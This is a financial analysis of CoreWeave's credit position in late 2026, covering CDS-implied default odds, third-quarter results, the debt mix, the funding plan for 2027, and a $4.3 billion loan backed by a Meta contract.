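For a given insurance price, a lower assumed recovery implies a lower chance of default. Each default costs the seller more, so the same price covers fewer defaults. The 20% column matters because S&P expected holders of CoreWeave's 2025 notes to recover only 10% to 30%. At a 20% recovery, the October price implied a default probability of a little under half, with larger losses if CoreWeave defaulted.

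All these figures assume that sellers of insurance charge only enough to cover their average loss. In practice they also want to be paid for taking the risk, because CoreWeave is most likely to default when demand for AI computing collapses, and their other investments would probably be losing money at the same time.

Suppose the real chance of default is 8% a year and lenders would recover 40%. The seller would then lose an average of 4.8% of the insured amount a year, or 480 basis points. If sellers demand another 520 basis points for bearing the risk, the insurance costs 1,000. The formula then gives a 57% chance of default over five years, although the real chance is 33%. The price alone doesn't show how much of the cost is expected loss and how much is payment for risk.

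Demand for insurance can also move its price without any news about the company. Banks and funds that have lent CoreWeave billions of dollars may buy protection to limit their exposure, and sellers will charge more when many of them want it at once. Reuters put the implied probability at about 30% a year earlier, which by the same method corresponds to insurance costing roughly 360 basis points. Investors saw more danger in CoreWeave's debt by October 2026, but some of the increase from 30% to 63% probably reflects a higher price for bearing the same risk.

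## November and December 2026: third-quarter results and a cheaper loan

On 10 November, four weeks after the October selloff, CoreWeave reported its first quarterly operating profit of 2026. It made $207 million from operations in the third quarter, but $846 million of net interest left it with a net loss of $709 million. It told analysts that day how it planned to keep building without selling more unsecured notes at October's yields. In early December it set terms on a loan backed by a Meta contract, at less than half the yield on those notes.

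### The third quarter

| $ million, unless stated | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,078 | 2,575 | 3,661 | 8,314 |
| Operating income (loss) | (144) | (49) | 207 | 14 |
| Interest expense, net | (536) | (640) | (846) | (2,022) |
| Net loss | (740) | (626) | (709) | (2,075) |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 26% | 25% | 23% | 24% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 1% | 5% | 10% or more | |
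| Backlog at quarter end ($bn) | 99.4 | 104 | 132.5 | |
| Debt at quarter end ($bn) | 24.9 | 35.1 | 46.9 | |

Revenue was 168% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Analysts had expected $3.55 billion, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). Much of the increase since the second quarter probably came from the 300 megawatts CoreWeave opened in June.

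Over nine months, CoreWeave's operations roughly broke even, so almost all of its $2.1 billion loss was interest. In the third quarter, the operating result improved by $256 million while interest rose by $206 million, the first time that year that the improvement exceeded the rise in interest. The net loss still grew from the second quarter because that quarter had included $125 million of other income.

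Reports differed on whether the loss was larger or smaller than expected. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, compared a loss of $1.27 a share with a forecast loss of $1.16, while Now Finance (2026), a Hong Kong news service, compared the $709 million loss with a forecast loss of $850 million. Wheatley says the $1.27 excludes share-based pay, but it matches the full net loss, so the $1.16 may not be comparable.

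The backlog rose by $28.5 billion, or about $32 billion with the quarter's revenue added back. CoreWeave had signed most of that by early August, so the increase is poor evidence of how customers behaved after the bonds started to fall.

### What became of the May forecasts

| | Forecast in May | Position in November |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 revenue | $12–13 billion | Forecast of $13–13.3 billion |
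| 2026 adjusted operating income | $900 million–1.1 billion | Forecast of $1.275–1.375 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | Low double digits by the fourth quarter | Double digits in the third |
| Active power | More than 1.7 GW by December | Already above 1.7 GW |
| Annualised revenue at year end | $18–19 billion | Forecast of $20–21 billion |
| 2026 capital expenditure | $31–35 billion | Forecast of $37–39 billion |

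CoreWeave was on course to meet or beat all its main operating forecasts from May, but it spent more than planned. It had also exceeded its second-quarter spending forecast of $7 billion to $9 billion, spending about $9.4 billion.

The margin is the most informative of these results. Agrawal, the chief financial officer, had blamed the first quarter's 1% margin on the timing of new sites. The margin returned to double digits within six months, as his explanation implied it would, and that would have been hard to achieve if CoreWeave's newer contracts were mostly unprofitable. Higher prices may raise the margin further. *CoreWeave Q2营收翻倍超预期* (杨, 2026) reports that in August Intrator, the chief executive, said he expected contracts signed in the second quarter to have contribution margins five to ten percentage points above those of other recent contracts. Few of those contracts can have been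 earning much by September.

The full-year forecast implies fourth-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion. If the third-quarter adjusted operating margin was between 10% and 12%, the forecast also implies fourth-quarter adjusted operating income of roughly $690 million to $860 million, or a margin in the mid-teens.

CoreWeave forecast $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion of interest for the same quarter. Adjusted operating income would cover roughly 60% to 80% of that, up from 4% in the first quarter, 20% in the second and a little over 40% in the third.

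On that trend, CoreWeave would cover its interest early in 2027. But it told investors to expect an adjusted profit only in the first half of 2028, which suggests that it expects interest and the cost of unopened sites to keep rising quickly throughout 2027. If it reached the $30 billion annual revenue rate it was aiming for by the end of that year, with a 17% adjusted margin, it would have about $5.1 billion a year to pay interest. Interest was already running at about $4.4 billion a year in late 2026, so it could grow by only about 16% before exceeding that amount, while revenue grew by more than half. A higher margin or cheaper debt would give CoreWeave more room.

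### "A structurally challenged business"

One analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". CoreWeave rents out machines bought with borrowed money, so it has to earn more on them than its lenders charge. The nine-month figures show that it hadn't yet done so in 2026.

Intrator answered that customers sign before CoreWeave invests, that the spending matches committed demand, and that customers usually help pay for it in advance, according to *AI需求韧性凸显 CoreWeave三季报超预期债务忧虑缓和* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The report adds that some analysts thought worries about financing were overdone because growing prepayments would reduce the need for outside capital.

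This is a good response to the fear that CoreWeave is building for customers who may not exist, but not to the complaint about returns, since a firm contract can still earn less than the cost of the debt behind it. The rising margin is a better response to that complaint. But "structurally" is too strong a word for a company whose interest coverage was improving this fast, at least while it can borrow at rates its contracts can support.

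The results didn't persuade investors in CoreWeave's notes. The 9.75% notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9% on 25 November, up from a mid-October peak of a little over 16%, and traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The shares rose as much as 11% in late trading on 10 November, then gave up the gain. By the start of December they were about 70% below their early-May high, as 中财网's *Meta合同支撑CoreWeave 45亿贷款测试AI融资能力* (2026) reports. A 70% fall from the $137.98 close on 6 May would put them at about $41, just above CoreWeave's $40 IPO price.

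### The plan for 2027

Agrawal told analysts that "at current yields" CoreWeave didn't intend to sell more parent-level unsecured debt through 2027. The company could therefore return to the bond market if yields fell. He also projected less than $5 billion of new debt at the parent over the same period. Both statements can hold if that debt comes from bank borrowing or from notes sold at lower yields.

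CoreWeave expected to get most of its money from four other sources, which Cape Fear Advisors sets out from the call:

- Loans backed by customer contracts, which CoreWeave said could cover 70% to 100% of the equipment they finance.
- Customer prepayments and deposits, including about $9 billion in the three months after the call. Customers had prepaid on 70% of the year's deals, in some cases for the whole value of the contract.
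- Vendor financing, in which equipment makers let CoreWeave pay for machines over time.
- Cash from its own operations.

CoreWeave also set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. At $41 each, they would raise about $1.4 billion, less than Nvidia had paid for 23 million shares in January.

The $9 billion is more than two and a half times what prepayments had added to operating cash in the first nine months of the year, $3.5 billion. At CoreWeave's usual prepayment rates, it would correspond to contracts worth $36 billion to $60 billion, more than the company added to its backlog in the third quarter. Some customers are therefore probably paying a larger share upfront than usual, or paying on contracts from several quarters at once. A customer that pays years ahead presumably wants a lower price or some other concession in return.

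### Where the year's debt went

CoreWeave had funded itself quite differently until then. Its debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, by Cape Fear Advisors' count from the quarterly report. Only $8.0 billion of that was in the subsidiaries that hold customer contracts. The other $17.9 billion was parent-company debt or vendor financing, including $14.5 billion of notes and convertible notes. Under the plan, CoreWeave therefore gives up, at least for now, the kind of borrowing that had supplied more than half of the year's new debt.

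Debt changed as follows in the third quarter alone.

| $ million | 30 June | 30 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 | 7,490 | 6,429 | −1,061 |
| DDTL 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5 | 6,153 | 11,210 | +5,057 |
| Vendor financing with recourse to the parent | 4,220 | 6,891 | +2,671 |
| Revolving credit facility | 0 | 1,200 | +1,200 |
| Convertible notes due 2033 | 0 | 4,200 | +4,200 |
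| Earlier notes, convertibles and other debt | About 17,200 | About 17,000 | |
| Total on the balance sheet | About 35,100 | About 46,900 | About +11,800 |

Contract-backed loans fell from 47% of CoreWeave's debt in March to 38% in September, so the company had been moving away from the structure it now wanted to rely on. The share fell because the parent company borrowed faster, while investors would still lend to it at under 10%. The three oldest contract-backed loans were shrinking on schedule, and the newer ones were growing as equipment arrived.

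Vendor financing is part of the new plan, but it doesn't reduce the parent's risk much, because the parent still owes the money. In March the effective rate on this kind of debt was about 10%. The main advantage of vendor financing is that suppliers want to sell the machines, so they may keep offering it when bond investors won't lend.

The repayments due in 2027 are a more immediate test. They rose from $6,184 million to $10,974 million in one quarter. If all the new vendor financing fell due in 2027, it would explain a little over half of the increase. The rest probably comes from newly drawn contract-backed loans. Repayments on these were starting in November 2026 for DDTL 5.0, in February 2027 for DDTL 5.5 and by mid-2027 for DDTL 4.0.

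Repayments on those loans should come from the customers' payments. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that, at the third quarter's pace, 43% to 62% of the principal due in 2027 falls outside the contract-backed loans. That would be $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, which the parent has to find elsewhere.

CoreWeave's parent-level needs for 2027 can be roughly estimated by assuming that it again spends $38 billion on equipment, the midpoint of its 2026 forecast.

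| $ billion, 2027 | Loans cover 90% of equipment | Loans cover 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's share of the equipment | 3.8 | 11.4 |
| Principal outside the contract-backed loans | 4.7–6.8 | 4.7–6.8 |
| Interest on unsecured notes | About 0.9 | About 0.9 |
| Total | 9.4–11.5 | 17.0–19.1 |

The $9 billion of prepayments and $5 billion of new parent debt would cover the total in the middle column but fall $3 billion to $5 billion short of the total in the right-hand column. CoreWeave would have to fill that gap with more prepayments, more vendor financing, share sales or spare cash from its clusters. Some of the $9 billion will go toward bills from late 2026.

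Another reason the middle column may be too optimistic is that a prepaid contract supports a smaller loan. CoreWeave can't count on collecting most of the price upfront and also borrowing 90% of the cost against the same contract. The filed agreements cover 60% to 90% of equipment costs, so a loan for 100%, the top of CoreWeave's range, would be new.

The plan is feasible but has little slack. It depends on customers with good credit, who can prepay and help CoreWeave borrow cheaply, and on CoreWeave opening sites on time so that those customers don't ask for their prepayments back.

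### Short contracts at $40 million a megawatt

CoreWeave could also raise cash by charging more for shorter commitments. It told analysts in November that short-term contracts were bringing in more than $40 million per megawatt a year, compared with $20 million to $25 million for four- and five-year contracts. Intrator said the shorter contracts let the company "earn premium returns" while prices were strong.

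A premium of 60% to 100% is far above the 23% that a three-year contract needed in the earlier example, where chip rents halve over five years. Both new prices are also more than double the roughly $9 million CoreWeave was earning per active megawatt in early 2026. Part of that gap is because newer chips do more work with the same power, and CoreWeave may also count megawatts differently in the two figures.

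CoreWeave didn't say how long the short contracts last. A megawatt rented for five years at $22.5 million a year brings in $112.5 million. If a short contract lasts one year and brings in $40 million, the same megawatt has to earn another $72.5 million over the next four years to match that, or about $18 million a year. The rent could therefore fall by 55% after the first year and CoreWeave would still earn as much as it would from the five-year contract.

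The same calculation can be read as a forecast of rents. If customers can pay either $40 million for one year or $22.5 million a year for five, the prices imply an average of about $18 million a year for the last four. That is consistent with buyers and sellers expecting the shortage to ease and rents to drop by more than half. The implied fall is probably exaggerated, because part of the one-year premium compensates CoreWeave for the risk of an empty cluster, and short contracts may mostly be for capacity that customers can use immediately. Even so, these prices would be odd if buyers and sellers expected the shortage to last until 2031.

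Moving to shorter contracts would reduce backlog relative to revenue. On 100 megawatts, the five-year contract adds $11.25 billion to backlog and the one-year contract adds $4 billion, but the one-year contract brings in 78% more revenue in its first year. A company selling more short contracts could report slower backlog growth while its business was improving, so investors would have to watch renewals instead.

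It would also make CoreWeave more exposed to the market price of computing. With one-year contracts, CoreWeave would have to find a customer for the same machines several times before repaying a five-year loan. That is profitable in a shortage, but if the shortage ended in 2028, contracts for much of the fleet could come up for renewal at the same time, when the parent would have few other ways to raise money.

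Short contracts also make the funding plan harder to carry out, because a one-year contract gives lenders very little assurance of repayment. Even DDTL 5.5, whose contracts average three years, covers only 70% of equipment costs.

### The December loan

The first test of the plan was a six-year loan to buy Nvidia chips for Meta. Accounts of its size differ because the banks reduced it during the sale. *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of $4.5 billion before the sale began. By 1 December the loan was $4.3 billion, the amount EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) gives for the final terms, with orders of more than $8 billion.

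Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged the loan and approached insurers and managers of collateralised loan obligations (funds that hold many corporate loans). Lenders put the money into an escrow account, from which CoreWeave draws as it buys chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia. The loan received an investment-grade rating and has an interest rate 3.25 percentage points over a benchmark, and the banks offered it at 98.5 to 99 cents on the dollar, for a yield of at least 7.6%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026).

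| Debt | Yield |
|---|---|
| Meta's five-year notes, sold in November | 5.85% |
| CoreWeave's December loan | 7.6% or more |
| Notes backed by SpaceX's chip leases | 8.26% |
| CoreWeave's unsecured notes due 2032 | About 16% |
| CoreWeave's unsecured notes due 2031, on 25 November | 17.9% |

The loan cost CoreWeave 1.75 percentage points more than Meta paid on its own notes and about 10 points less than investors wanted on CoreWeave's 2031 notes. On $4.3 billion, that 10-point difference comes to more than $400 million a year in interest.

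The December loan for Meta's chips still cost more than the one CoreWeave had raised against Meta's contracts in March. The floating-rate part of the March loan, DDTL 4.0, had a margin of 2.25 points, a full point lower. The December loan's yield was also above the 7% to 7.5% that CoreWeave had indicated on its November call. Orders came to nearly twice the amount on offer. A borrower would normally hope to use such demand to cut the price or borrow more, but CoreWeave did neither.

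### Whose promise the lenders are buying

In late November, before CoreWeave had filed an agreement, Cape Fear Advisors described three possible arrangements for the "Meta-backed" loan. Meta could guarantee repayment, as the term can suggest. It could promise to pay for the chips whatever happens, even if the equipment fails, as SpaceX reportedly does under one of its leases. Or the lenders could accept the risk that CoreWeave delivers late or badly, and protect themselves through the terms of the loan.

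DDTL 4.0 works in the last of these ways, and the December loan seems to as well, judging by its price. If Meta had guaranteed the loan, lenders would probably have charged less than 1.75 points above the rate on Meta's own notes, though they would still have charged some premium because the loan is harder to sell.

On that reading, the lenders rely on Meta to pay for working capacity and on CoreWeave to provide it. They don't need CoreWeave to make a profit or its notes to recover, and they don't rely much on the resale value of the chips, provided the contract lasts as long as the loan. Faisal links the loan to Meta's $14.2 billion commitment, which runs through 2031, but a six-year loan made in December 2026 would end a year later. Meta's $21 billion order, which lasts until 20 December 2032, would match the loan's term much better.

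The lenders can't separate themselves from CoreWeave entirely. A cash trap like DDTL 4.0's would keep the subsidiary's spare cash for them if the parent went bankrupt, but the clusters would still need CoreWeave's engineers and software to run. A bankruptcy that disrupted the service could give Meta grounds to stop paying, whatever the lenders had agreed with the subsidiary.

The cheap loan is less good for the parent's other creditors. Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, argues that the difference in yields shows shareholders may be last in line. Shareholders are always last, but each strong contract that CoreWeave pledges also puts more lenders ahead of its noteholders. The noteholders may still be better off, because the alternative was to fund the same chips with more notes at 16% or 18%, and those notes would have competed with theirs.

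For the parent, the share of spending the loan covers matters almost as much as the rate. CoreWeave said in November that the loan would finance more than 90% of the associated spending. At 90%, $4.3 billion would support about $4.8 billion of equipment, and the parent would have to provide less than $500 million. At DDTL 5.5's 70%, a loan of the same size would have required more than $1.8 billion from the parent. But $4.8 billion is about an eighth of what CoreWeave planned to spend in 2026, and most of its other customers don't have a credit rating like Meta's.
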